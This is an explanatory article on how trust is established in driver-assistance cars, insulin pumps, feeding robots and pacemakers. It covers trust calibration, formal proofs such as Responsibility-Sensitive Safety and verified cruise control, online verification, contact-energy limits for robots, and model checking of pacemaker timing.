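# Semi-autonomous vehicles and assistive medical devices: how trust in systems that act near people is established

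## The systems, the people near them and the meaning of provable trust

Semi-autonomous vehicles and assistive medical devices measure the road or a human body, compute a response and carry it out physically, while a person keeps part of the control. Assistive devices support or replace a bodily function or movement; they include insulin pumps, pacemakers, exoskeletons, powered wheelchairs and feeding arms. The people closest to these vehicles and devices cannot check each action. A driver cannot inspect every small steering correction, and a patient sleeps through many of an insulin pump's doses. Both must rely on work that other people did beforehand, such as proofs, tests, trials and accident reports. The phrase "provable trust" can refer to several quite different results of that work.

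### Three devices

A car with driver assistance stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Cameras, often together with radar, detect lane markings and other road users, and a computer controls the steering, motor and brakes. The driver watches the road and can override the system at any time with the wheel or a pedal, so the driver and the system share control. A mistake can injure the driver and passengers, as well as cyclists or people in other cars, who did not choose the system and usually cannot tell that it is on.

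An automated insulin pump treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and a small motor pushes insulin through a thin tube into the tissue. Most users still tell the device when they eat, because pumped insulin takes longer to act than food does. Clinicians choose the settings, and a parent may carry the controls for a small child. Only the patient is in direct danger. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizure, coma or death, and although the pump can withhold further doses, it can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Too little insulin over many hours leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

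Robot arms that feed people are still mostly research machines. The one in *WAFFLE* (2025) is a Kinova arm with seven joints. It picks up a piece of fruit, carries it to a waiting point, locates the eater's mouth and moves there. A model uses data from wearable sensors to estimate when the person is ready for a bite, and signals the arm to stop or proceed. Users choose a threshold that makes the arm more or less assertive. Two people tried it at home: a man with a spinal-cord injury, who can hardly move his head and needs the food placed inside his mouth, and a woman with multiple sclerosis, who prefers to take it from just outside. This difference greatly affects the risk, because someone who cannot pull back cannot avoid a fork that keeps moving. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) identifies excessive force on the mouth as the hazard, and uses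 a simulated head because testing different motions on real users raises ethical and safety problems. A few feeding robots have worked in homes, offices and cafeterias. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), real-world evaluations have gone well for safety and comfort, but cost, complexity and limited adaptability remain barriers.

### Level 2 and automated driving

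SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as *J3016*, defines the six levels, 0 to 5, that engineers use to describe how a car and its driver divide the work of driving. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed together and responds to some objects and events. The driver does the rest, supervises the system and remains responsible. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is active, usually only in the conditions it was designed for, and nobody has to supervise it. A Level 3 system may still request that a person take over, and then keeps driving for at least several seconds. Level 4 and 5 systems must be able to bring the car to a safe state without help.

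These levels assign people roles, whether or not they carry them out. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on. That person still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Much of the trouble with Level 2 comes from drivers not doing what their role requires.

Carmakers have lately been moving towards systems that the driver must supervise. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (April 2026) reports that hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading, while BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and the analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. They cite high cost, weak demand, narrow operating conditions and the manufacturer's liability when a Level 3 system is active. Cars that do most of the driving while a human remains responsible for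 all of it therefore look likely to stay common for some years.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In the psychology of automation, trust is an attitude that a person holds. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, a driver may trust lane centring completely and still leave it off because the exit is a minute away.

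Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on, regardless of how people feel about it. It is always specific to a use and a set of conditions, so a car may deserve reliance on a dry motorway but very little on a snowy lane.

Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") falls short of them. Lee and See also define the resolution of trust as how sharply it changes when capability changes, so a patient who feels equally confident in a fresh glucose sensor and a failing one has poor resolution. They define specificity as whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the whole machine. For example, a driver may trust the car to steer but take over the braking at every junction.

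Bad calibration leads to what Parasuraman and Riley, in 1997, called "misuse", or overreliance on automation, and "disuse", or neglect of it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley found that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. As an invented example, suppose that glucose is dangerously low in 1 per cent of the periods a glucose alarm covers, and that the alarm sounds in 95 per cent of those periods and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. About five alarms in six are then false, so a tired patient who silences the device is responding quite sensibly.

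Improving a machine does not necessarily improve the calibration of people's trust in it. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets United Nations rules for the type approval (permission from an authority before sale) of Level 2 systems, the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to expect it always to work, and the less they supervise it. The rules require the car to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, but UNECE concedes that this cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind has wandered. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and the driver misses one error in a hundred, so that there is a crash every 100,000 kilometres. Engineers then cut the errors to one every 10,000 kilometres, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, so there is now a crash every 50,000 kilometres. These figures are again invented, and it would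 take experiments and crash records to establish whether real drivers relax that much. But the safety of a supervised system depends on both how often the system makes errors and how often the driver misses them, and work on the machine alone directly improves only the first.

### Specifications, assumptions and guarantees

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example for explaining the vocabulary of proof, though SAE International does not count it as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A camera photographs the road, and a learned detector (a neural network that engineers trained on labelled images) marks the pedestrians and vehicles in each picture. A controller uses the detector's output to compute whether to brake. If it brakes, how quickly the car slows depends on its brakes and tyres and on its surroundings, which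 include the road surface, the weather, other people and the driver's use of the pedals. The camera then photographs the changed scene, and the loop repeats.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do. For this system it might read: the car never touches a stationary obstacle in its lane. Let the car travel at speed *v*, let τ be the delay between the detector's report and the moment the brakes act, and let *b* be the deceleration. The car covers a distance *v*τ before it starts to slow and *v*²/2*b* while slowing, so it stops in time whenever the detector reports the obstacle at a distance greater than

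*v*τ + *v*²/2*b*.

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second before braking and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, stops in 10 + 25 = 35 metres.

This small result is a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the stated assumptions allow. It covers every speed up to 72 km/h and every obstacle position beyond 35 metres, which no finite list of test drives could do. An assumption is a condition about people, sensors or surroundings that the proof takes as given. There are at least three here: the tyres grip well enough for the full deceleration, the detector reports every obstacle in time, and the driver does not cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the same car needs 60 metres to stop. If the detector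 still reports the obstacle at 35 metres, the car hits it at about 51 km/h, even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether an assumption such as the grip of the road still holds, but then they have to show that the monitor raises the alarm early enough.

The assumption about the detector is the hardest to prove, because nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Engineers therefore tend to specify how the whole car must behave and work out from that what the detector must do.

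Legal requirements are often looser than a specification in this sense. UNECE uses three kinds of requirement for Level 2 systems. A system must do what it "shall" do in all relevant tests, but circumstances may prevent it from doing what it "shall aim to" do. For what it "shall be designed to" do, an assessor learns more from the design than from the performance. UNECE also accepts that a car may not comply fully with every country's traffic law during some manoeuvres, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate, which a formal proof would have to list as an assumption about a person.

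Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification is what users need. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. A car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag meets a requirement never to hit an obstacle, but eventually the driver behind will run into it. A pump that delivers nothing meets a requirement never to overdose the patient, but it leaves the patient untreated.

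### Three things that "provable trust" can mean

Engineers might prove something about the machine itself, such as that an insulin pump never infuses more than a fixed maximum in any hour, whatever glucose readings it receives. Such a proof needs few assumptions about people, so it is less likely to depend on a false one, but for the same reason it shows little about how the patient will do. A dose well under the maximum can still be too much for someone who has skipped lunch.

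Some guarantees can only be proved about a machine and a person together. *When to trust a self-driving car* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) gives the example of a pacemaker, which reads electrical signals in the heart and sends a pulse when one is due. The basic guarantee is a heart rate of 60 to 100 beats per minute. Because this depends on the heart as well as the device, researchers modelled both, joined the two models and verified the combination. An equivalent proof for Level 2 driving would need a model of when drivers look away and how fast they respond. The proof would be only as good as that model, and a driver's attention is much harder to model than a heartbeat. The result might also have to be stated as a probability. Kwiatkowska illustrates the form with a chance of less than 0.001 that the car crashes in the next hour, though this would be far too weak as an actual target, since it permits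 roughly one crash per thousand hours.

**Evidence strong enough to justify reliance.** In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), Leahy, Asgari and colleagues ask for "justified confidence" in safe and correct operation, and call the process of establishing it verification. Kwiatkowska reserves that word for proof that a model satisfies its specification, so two experts can agree that a system has been verified and mean different things. Confidence can be well justified without proof. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a robot completed roughly 2,000 feedings with nine able-bodied participants. Even if none of those feedings had caused harm and later use were exactly like them, they would only rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate of harm above about 1 in 670. A person who takes fifty bites a day from the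 robot would take 670 in less than two weeks. Later use would also differ from these trials, because able-bodied people can turn their heads away. The team also worked with nine people with motor impairments, whose experience is more relevant to the intended users.

Only the proof about the machine and the proof about machine and person together are proofs in the mathematical sense. Evidence that justifies reliance is a matter of degree, and more of it can always arrive, including evidence that points the other way. In practice designers often need all of these, and they may set them out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main kinds of evidence answer different questions:

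| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Does a model of the system meet its specification in every case the assumptions allow? |
| Tests and simulation | How does the system, or a computer model of it, perform in the situations engineers chose to try? |
| Experiments with users | How do people understand the system, supervise it and rely on it? |
| Records from everyday use | How often do failures and injuries occur among ordinary users, in conditions nobody selected? |
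| Accident investigation | What sequence of events led to this particular injury, and which assumption failed? |

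## Proofs that cars and robots keep a safe distance

A car braking for a stationary obstacle needs only enough room to respond and stop. More often, it is following another moving car that can brake without warning. Researchers have proved a good deal about this situation, which they can describe in terms of speeds, distances and braking rates. Similar proofs cover robot arms that work beside people. But a robot that feeds or dresses someone has to touch them, so a proof about distance cannot be enough.

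### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Their simplest rule is that a car must not hit the one ahead, and they derive a minimum gap from it.

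Suppose that the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to *b_max* until it stops. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b_min* or harder. Its total travel has three parts:

- *v_r*·ρ is the distance it covers during the response time at its initial speed, *v_r*.
- ½·*a*·ρ² is the additional distance it covers by accelerating.
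- (*v_r* + ρ·*a*)²/(2·*b_min*) is its braking distance from the higher speed it has now reached.

The front car starts at speed *v_f* and travels *v_f*²/(2·*b_max*) before it stops, which gives the rear car some extra room. The minimum gap is therefore

*d* = *v_r*·ρ + ½·*a*·ρ² + (*v_r* + ρ·*a*)²/(2·*b_min*) − *v_f*²/(2·*b_max*),

or zero if the result is negative.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough to rule out a collision at any time during braking because, in the model, the rear car is assumed to brake more weakly than the front car. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

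Here is the calculation in metres for two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b_min* = 4 and *b_max* = 8 metres per second squared:

| Term | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the initial speed during the response | 15.00 | 45.00 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Rear car's braking distance | 120.13 | 136.13 |
| Front car's stopping distance (subtracted) | 56.25 | 56.25 |
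| Minimum gap | about 79 | about 127 |

One more second of response time adds 48 metres to the safe gap. Half a second is realistic for a computer, while 1.5 seconds is closer to what an attentive driver needs. If a driver-assistance system leaves hard braking to the driver, the longer gap applies, and a driver looking at a phone needs even more.

The braking rates matter just as much. Suppose that the front car brakes harder than the proof assumes, at 10 metres per second squared. It then stops 11 metres sooner, and a rear car that kept exactly the 79-metre gap and did no more than the rule requires would hit it at about 34 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are. A higher *b_max* makes the assumption more likely to hold but lengthens the gap. If *b_max* is infinite, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead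 as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows from 79 to 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads.

People still disagree about what the values should be. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar formula with values linked to UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and braking at 7 for the front car, and requires a gap of 2 metres once both have stopped. For two cars at 30 metres per second, this gives a distance of about 73 metres. According to *ScenePilot* (2026), RSS distances are conservative and can overestimate the room a car needs in a near miss,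 because the formula assumes both a long response time and weak braking. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead increases the distance in bad conditions, by assuming weaker braking on slippery surfaces and adding a margin that grows with speed and shrinks as visibility improves. This removes the fixed assumption about grip, but the distance now depends on perceiving the road surface correctly.

A safe gap at one moment does not prevent a crash a minute later, so the rule also prescribes what RSS calls a "proper response". As soon as the gap becomes too short, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* for the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not set off. The proof is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the formula guarantees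 that the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies each time this happens, for the whole journey.

In traffic, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest. The other rules forbid reckless cutting in, require caution where visibility is poor, and do not let a car take right of way unless other drivers give it. The last rule requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. These rules all concern the car's decisions. RSS handles sensing errors separately and assumes that the hardware and software have no faults.

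### Theorem-proved cruise control

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) had already proved a closely related result in *Adaptive Cruise Control* and had a computer check the proof. They describe the cars as a hybrid system, in which controllers make decisions at separate moments while the cars move continuously. Each car receives new information at least once every ε seconds. The leading car may accelerate or brake in any way its engine and brakes allow. The follower may always brake, and may stay still if it has stopped, but it may choose any other acceleration only if the gap passes a test.

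The test is written differently from the RSS formula but expands to the same distance, with ε in place of the response time. The two groups reached the same requirement, one starting from control theory and the other from an interpretation of the legal duty of care.

Loos and colleagues proved that the follower never hits the leader by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. Their invariant is that if both cars braked now, the follower weakly and the leader as hard as possible, the follower would still stop behind the leader. They then checked the follower's options. Braking and staying still both preserve the invariant. Any other acceleration does too, because the test leaves enough room for the follower to accelerate fully for ε seconds while the leader brakes. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, verified the argument.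 The proof uses symbols for braking, acceleration and delay, so it holds for any values that satisfy the stated conditions.

The proof then extends from two cars to a lane with any number of cars. Small delays could add up along the line until a car near the back has no time to stop, but the proof shows that this cannot happen in the model. It next covers cars joining and leaving the lane, provided that a joining car leaves a safe gap ahead and behind, and finally any number of lanes. Because the proof is modular, an engineer who changes the controller has to prove only the two-car case again.

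The proof for two cars restricts only the following car, so it could apply to a single car with verified cruise control behind an ordinary driver. The proof for the whole motorway requires every car to obey the rules, which is far from true of present traffic. Both assume straight lanes, accurate information and brakes that act as soon as the controller applies them. Loos and colleagues left sensor inaccuracy and curved lanes to future work. Their model lets a driver override the system by braking, but the proof does not cover a driver who presses the accelerator when the gap is too short.

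A proof about a model does not automatically apply to the program that runs in the car. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* starts from an abstract controller, uses the prover KeYmaera to show that a more detailed design preserves its safety, and then implements the design in Simulink, a widely used tool for control software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a later version of the prover, to prove that the RSS following-distance rule prevents collisions, then translates the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof. Monitors derived from the model check whether simulated cars move as it predicts, which can reveal errors in the model that the proof cannot.

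### Checking each manoeuvre before the car makes it

In online verification, a car proves while driving that its next manoeuvre is safe. Its designers therefore do not have to anticipate every kind of traffic situation, as they would with a fixed rule. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014).

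The method relies on reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state something could be in at a given time, whatever it does within assumed limits. Suppose a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 metres per second, the car has measured their position to within 20 centimetres, and their speed can change by at most 0.6 metres per second every second. After two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.2 metres further along. After four seconds, the range is 0.6 to 10.6 metres. The sets grow so quickly that a car planning far ahead this way would soon have to treat the whole road as blocked.

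Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, deal with this by proving only a short stretch at a time. The car repeats these steps continually:

1. It computes the space that each other road user could occupy over the next few seconds, allowing for measurement errors. To keep these regions manageable, it assumes at first that people obey traffic rules, for example by not driving backwards or changing into an oncoming lane. If somebody breaks a rule, it drops that assumption for that road user.
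2. It takes the first part of the route that its ordinary planner proposes and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking or moving onto a free hard shoulder.
3. It computes the space that it could itself occupy along this combined path, given sensor noise and imperfect steering and braking.
4. If its own space and everyone else's never overlap at the same moment, it drives the first part of the path and starts again. If they might overlap, or the computer fails to finish in time, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the last successful check.

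The car always has a manoeuvre in memory that it has proved safe, and it replaces that manoeuvre only once it has proved another one safe. The planner can therefore be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff tested this on two simulated scenes. In one, the car is following another at 23 metres per second on a motorway when a vehicle in the next lane may cut in, and the fail-safe manoeuvre takes the car onto the shoulder. In the other, a pedestrian steps into the road against a red light. The computation took 16 milliseconds in the first scene and 14 in the second, which is fast enough for driving. The model's limits deserve some suspicion, though, because the pedestrian's acceleration is capped at 0.6 metres per second squared, which a child who breaks into a run can easily exceed. The child could then be outside the region that the car treats as covering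 everywhere the pedestrian could be.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, applied the method to critical situations recorded in city traffic. They aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. In their tests the car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This is strong evidence that the safety comes from the check and not from the planner. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a press release from the researchers' university, TUM, the team ran the evaluation in a virtual environment built from data collected on test drives in Munich. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a later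 version that runs in real time, which they also tried on the road in a BMW 7 Series. Such drives can show that the computer keeps up and that the car follows its planned path, but they are far too few to show how often real people go beyond the assumed limits.

These methods leave out the shared control that defines driver assistance. CPS-VO's *Provably Safe Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems with Humans-in-the-Loop* outlines a project on cars that would continuously adjust their degree of autonomy according to certified ranges of uncertainty about the driver's behaviour. It describes an aim rather than a result, and certifying those ranges would be the hard part.

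### Freedom from blame and freedom from harm

RSS and legal safety both promise only that the car will not cause an accident. Under RSS, as *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) explains, whichever vehicle departed from the proper response is responsible for a collision. An obvious objection to both is that a passenger injured when a speeding car hits theirs gains little from a proof that their own car was not at fault.

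Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their guarantee is limited and argue that nothing stronger is possible. A car on a busy motorway can have vehicles on every side, and it cannot protect itself if one of them swerves into it. Every road with more than two lanes in one direction produces this situation, so a manufacturer could avoid it only by keeping the car parked. They also require the car to avoid any accident it can, even one for which it would not be to blame. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car must swerve into the next lane if that causes no other collision, even though this breaks the rules about lane markings. If all road users followed RSS and stayed within its assumptions, there would be no accidents.

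The first reply works against anyone who demands absolute safety. But a buyer still cannot learn from it how often a blameless car will crash, because that depends on how often other people drive badly. The accident-free world likewise requires human drivers to follow the rules. Under legal safety, the car also stops assuming that a road user will obey a rule once that person has broken it. This helps if the car sees the violation early, but if a driver runs a red light a few metres away, it may be too late for any manoeuvre to avoid a crash.

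Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". This is partly true by definition, because the model defines responsibility as a failure to respond properly. A theorem cannot establish whether that definition matches what courts and ordinary people mean by causing an accident, so the definition needs validation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do list agreement with human judgement among the goals of their model.

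Some proofs address harm more directly, by setting an upper limit on how severe a crash can be. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, studied two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 to 50 metres apart, when the first one brakes. They divided the gaps and reaction times (0.7 to 2.4 seconds) into 170 combinations, and for each one their software either proved that there would be no collision or calculated an upper limit on the impact speed. With a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 metres per second, or 63 km/h. Weighting the limits by how common each gap and reaction time is gave an expected worst-case impact of 2.86 metres per second. A designer can learn much more about injuries from these figures than from a verdict of safe or unsafe. But the guarantee is partly statistical, because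 the software learned from sample simulations how strongly a small change in the starting conditions affects the outcome.

### Robots that stop before contact

Factories have long kept people safe by stopping a robot before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a minimum separation distance for this:

*S* = *S_h* + *S_r* + *S_s* + *C* + *Z_d* + *Z_r*.

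*S_h* is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops, *S_r* is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and *S_s* is its stopping distance. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and the two *Z* terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then travels 15 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds it needs to stop. Let *C* be 20 centimetres and the position errors 5 centimetres and 1 centimetre. The required distance is then 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.15 metres. As in RSS, the result depends on assumed limits to what others do. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is a standard value, but a person who falls towards the robot can move faster.

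Assistive robots cannot keep a metre away from people, as a welding robot can, because they have to touch them to do their job. A feeding robot has to bring a fork to someone's lips, and a dressing robot has to pull a sleeve along an arm. A factory robot's proof treats stopping as safe, but if an assistive robot stops with a fork in someone's mouth, or with their elbow caught in a sleeve, the person may be unable to get free. Proofs for assistive robots therefore need limits on force, speed or energy, and a better definition of a safe final state.

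### Limiting the energy of contact

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a system that permits contact but limits the robot's kinetic energy when it occurs. A shield is software that checks a robot's intended movements and replaces those it cannot prove safe. SARA shield works much like online verification in a car. In each control cycle, it adds a braking movement to the robot's next short step and computes where the robot and each part of the person's body could be. If contact is impossible, the robot continues at full speed.

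If the robot and the person can come into contact, the shield works out whether the robot could trap the person. A blow to an arm that is free to move does much less damage than the same blow to an arm pressed against a table. In earlier experiments with sharp tools, serious skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part could move away. The shield rules out trapping if the space between the robot and a solid surface is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from that surface. It also considers several body parts together, because a robot might pin both hands at once. Finally, it checks that the robot's energy is below the limit for that body part and type of contact. If it isn't, the shield carries out the last braking movement it verified.

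The limits for a blunt tool are 0.49 joules for the hand and 0.11 joules for the face. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so these limits can be converted into speeds. In the team's collision tests, the arm's effective mass at the point of contact was about 4.3 kilograms. At that mass, 0.11 joules corresponds to 0.23 metres per second, slightly below the 0.25 metres per second at which any contact counts as safe under the 2024 final draft of a robot standard. For a trapped face and a tool with a sharp edge, the limit is 0.02 joules, or about 0.1 metres per second. A single speed limit therefore does not suit every tool and every part of the body.

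To compare methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary robot. They then simulated how much of its programmed movement the robot would have completed under each method:

| Method | Movement completed with a blunt tool | Provably safe under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
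| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

A more detailed proof lets the robot keep moving, so safety and usefulness conflict less than they appear to in the first row. With a real robot working beside a person, the shield achieved 93.7 per cent and stopping at the last moment achieved 55.9 per cent, close to the simulation results.

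The team also tested physical contact with the robot. For trapping, they drove the robot against a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. For free contact, the robot struck a pendulum 150 times, at five energy limits and with six different weights, and the pendulum's swing never indicated more energy than allowed. At higher speeds the pendulum received much less energy than expected. Thumm and colleagues had assumed that the collisions were elastic, but suggest that they may not have been. In that case the pendulum measures the energy that the robot passes on, which matters for injury, but not all the energy that the robot had.

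The claim that the robot will not harm people therefore depends on an assumption about where injury begins. The face and chest limits for blunt tools come from the robot standard, while most of those for sharp tools come from experiments. The team assumes that human skin behaves like the animal dew claws used as a substitute. Results from studies of when people begin to feel pain also vary widely. A frail person or someone with damaged skin may need lower limits than either source provides.

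Feeding would require further changes to SARA shield. It has limits for the hand, the lower and upper arm, the chest and the face, but none for the inside of the mouth, and its tool shapes do not include the points of a fork. It assumes that people do not move into a harmful contact, but someone being fed leans forward to take the food and may have involuntary spasms. The person's head could also be trapped against a wheelchair's headrest, even with no wall or table nearby, so the system would have to account for the headrest. For dressing, the difficulty is sustained force. SARA shield limits the first impact, and the team used a separate force sensor to stop the robot within a tenth of a second if it kept pressing. A sleeve pulls on the arm for as long as dressing takes, and the proof places no limit on that steady force.

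## Proofs about pacemakers and drug pumps

A pacemaker's safety depends largely on when it sends or withholds a pulse. Its software responds to a handful of events and measures a few intervals, so a computer can check every order in which the events might occur. A drug pump's control software is simple enough to check in a similar way, but a dose's effect depends on the patient's body, which is much harder to model.

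### One timing rule and every order of events

In a healthy heart, an electrical signal makes the two upper chambers (the atria) contract, pauses briefly, and then reaches the two lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump the blood out. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in the right atrium and another in the right ventricle, and each wire can both sense a beat and trigger one. If a doctor sets a lower limit of 60 beats a minute, the ventricles must beat within 1,000 milliseconds of their last beat, either on their own or because the pacemaker triggers them.

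Engineers can write this rule as a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks. The simplest version has one state, "waiting", and one clock, *t*:

- When the wire senses a ventricular beat, *t* returns to zero.
- When *t* reaches 1,000 ms, the pacemaker sends a pulse and *t* returns to zero.
- The machine may not stay in "waiting" once *t* has passed 1,000 ms.

This version can hardly go wrong, but a real pacemaker also has to coordinate the atria and ventricles, so it uses several timers. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, modelled such a device from descriptions by the manufacturer Boston Scientific. After a ventricular beat, their pacemaker waits 850 ms for an atrial beat and paces the atria if none comes. After an atrial beat, it waits 150 ms for a ventricular beat before pacing the ventricles. It never paces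 the ventricles within 400 ms of their last beat, and for 100 ms after each ventricular beat it does not act on atrial signals, which may be noise.

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. A beat could arrive at infinitely many moments, but the pacemaker compares its clocks with only a few fixed numbers, so the checker can treat whole ranges of times as one case. After a ventricular beat at 0 ms, these are the main cases:

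| Next event | Response of the pacemaker | Latest time of the next ventricular beat |
|---|---|---|
| The ventricles beat by themselves | Restarts the clock | Before 1,000 ms |
| The atria beat within 100 ms | None, so one of the other cases follows | 1,000 ms |
| The atria beat at time *x*, between 100 and 850 ms | Paces the ventricles at *x* + 150 ms, or at 400 ms if that is later | 1,000 ms |
| Nothing happens for 850 ms | Paces the atria, then the ventricles 150 ms later | 1,000 ms |

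The checker follows each case until it reaches only states it has already examined. If a path breaks the rule, the checker prints the sequence of events, called a counterexample. If someone mistakenly set the atrial wait to 900 ms, the counterexample would be no natural heartbeat, followed by an atrial pulse at 900 ms and a ventricular pulse at 1,050 ms.

Jiang and colleagues used the model checker UPPAAL and modeled a heart that could beat at any moment. They proved that the pacemaker kept to both the lower limit on heart rate and the upper limit of one paced beat per 400 ms, or 150 a minute. The upper limit covers only paced beats because a pacemaker cannot slow a heart that is racing by itself. This proof was for one typical group of settings. In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues later checked both limits for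 all 8,000 combinations of settings.

### A dangerous loop that breaks no rule

A pacemaker can obey both limits and still drive a healthy heart too fast. Doctors call this pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. One form begins with an early extra beat in the ventricles:

1. The signal from the extra beat travels backwards to the atria.
2. The pacemaker senses it there and cannot distinguish it from an ordinary atrial beat.
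3. The pacemaker waits 150 ms, or longer if the upper limit requires it, and paces the ventricles.
4. The signal from that beat also travels backwards, and the cycle repeats.

If the backward journey takes 175 ms, the next pulse is due after 325 ms. The upper limit delays it to 400 ms, so the heart beats 150 times a minute for as long as the loop lasts, even if the patient is asleep. Every interval is still between 400 and 1,000 ms, so the proven limits hold. Tests that feed signals to the pacemaker alone cannot reveal the problem either, because each pulse is a correct response to the signal before it.

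Jiang and colleagues at first failed to find this loop with the checker. They had limited the model to healthy heart rates, and its atria and ventricles beat independently, so no signal could travel backwards. The loop appeared once they added conduction between the chambers. Such proofs can therefore mislead, because a checker reports no violation both when the device is safe and when the heart model lacks the mechanism that makes the device dangerous.

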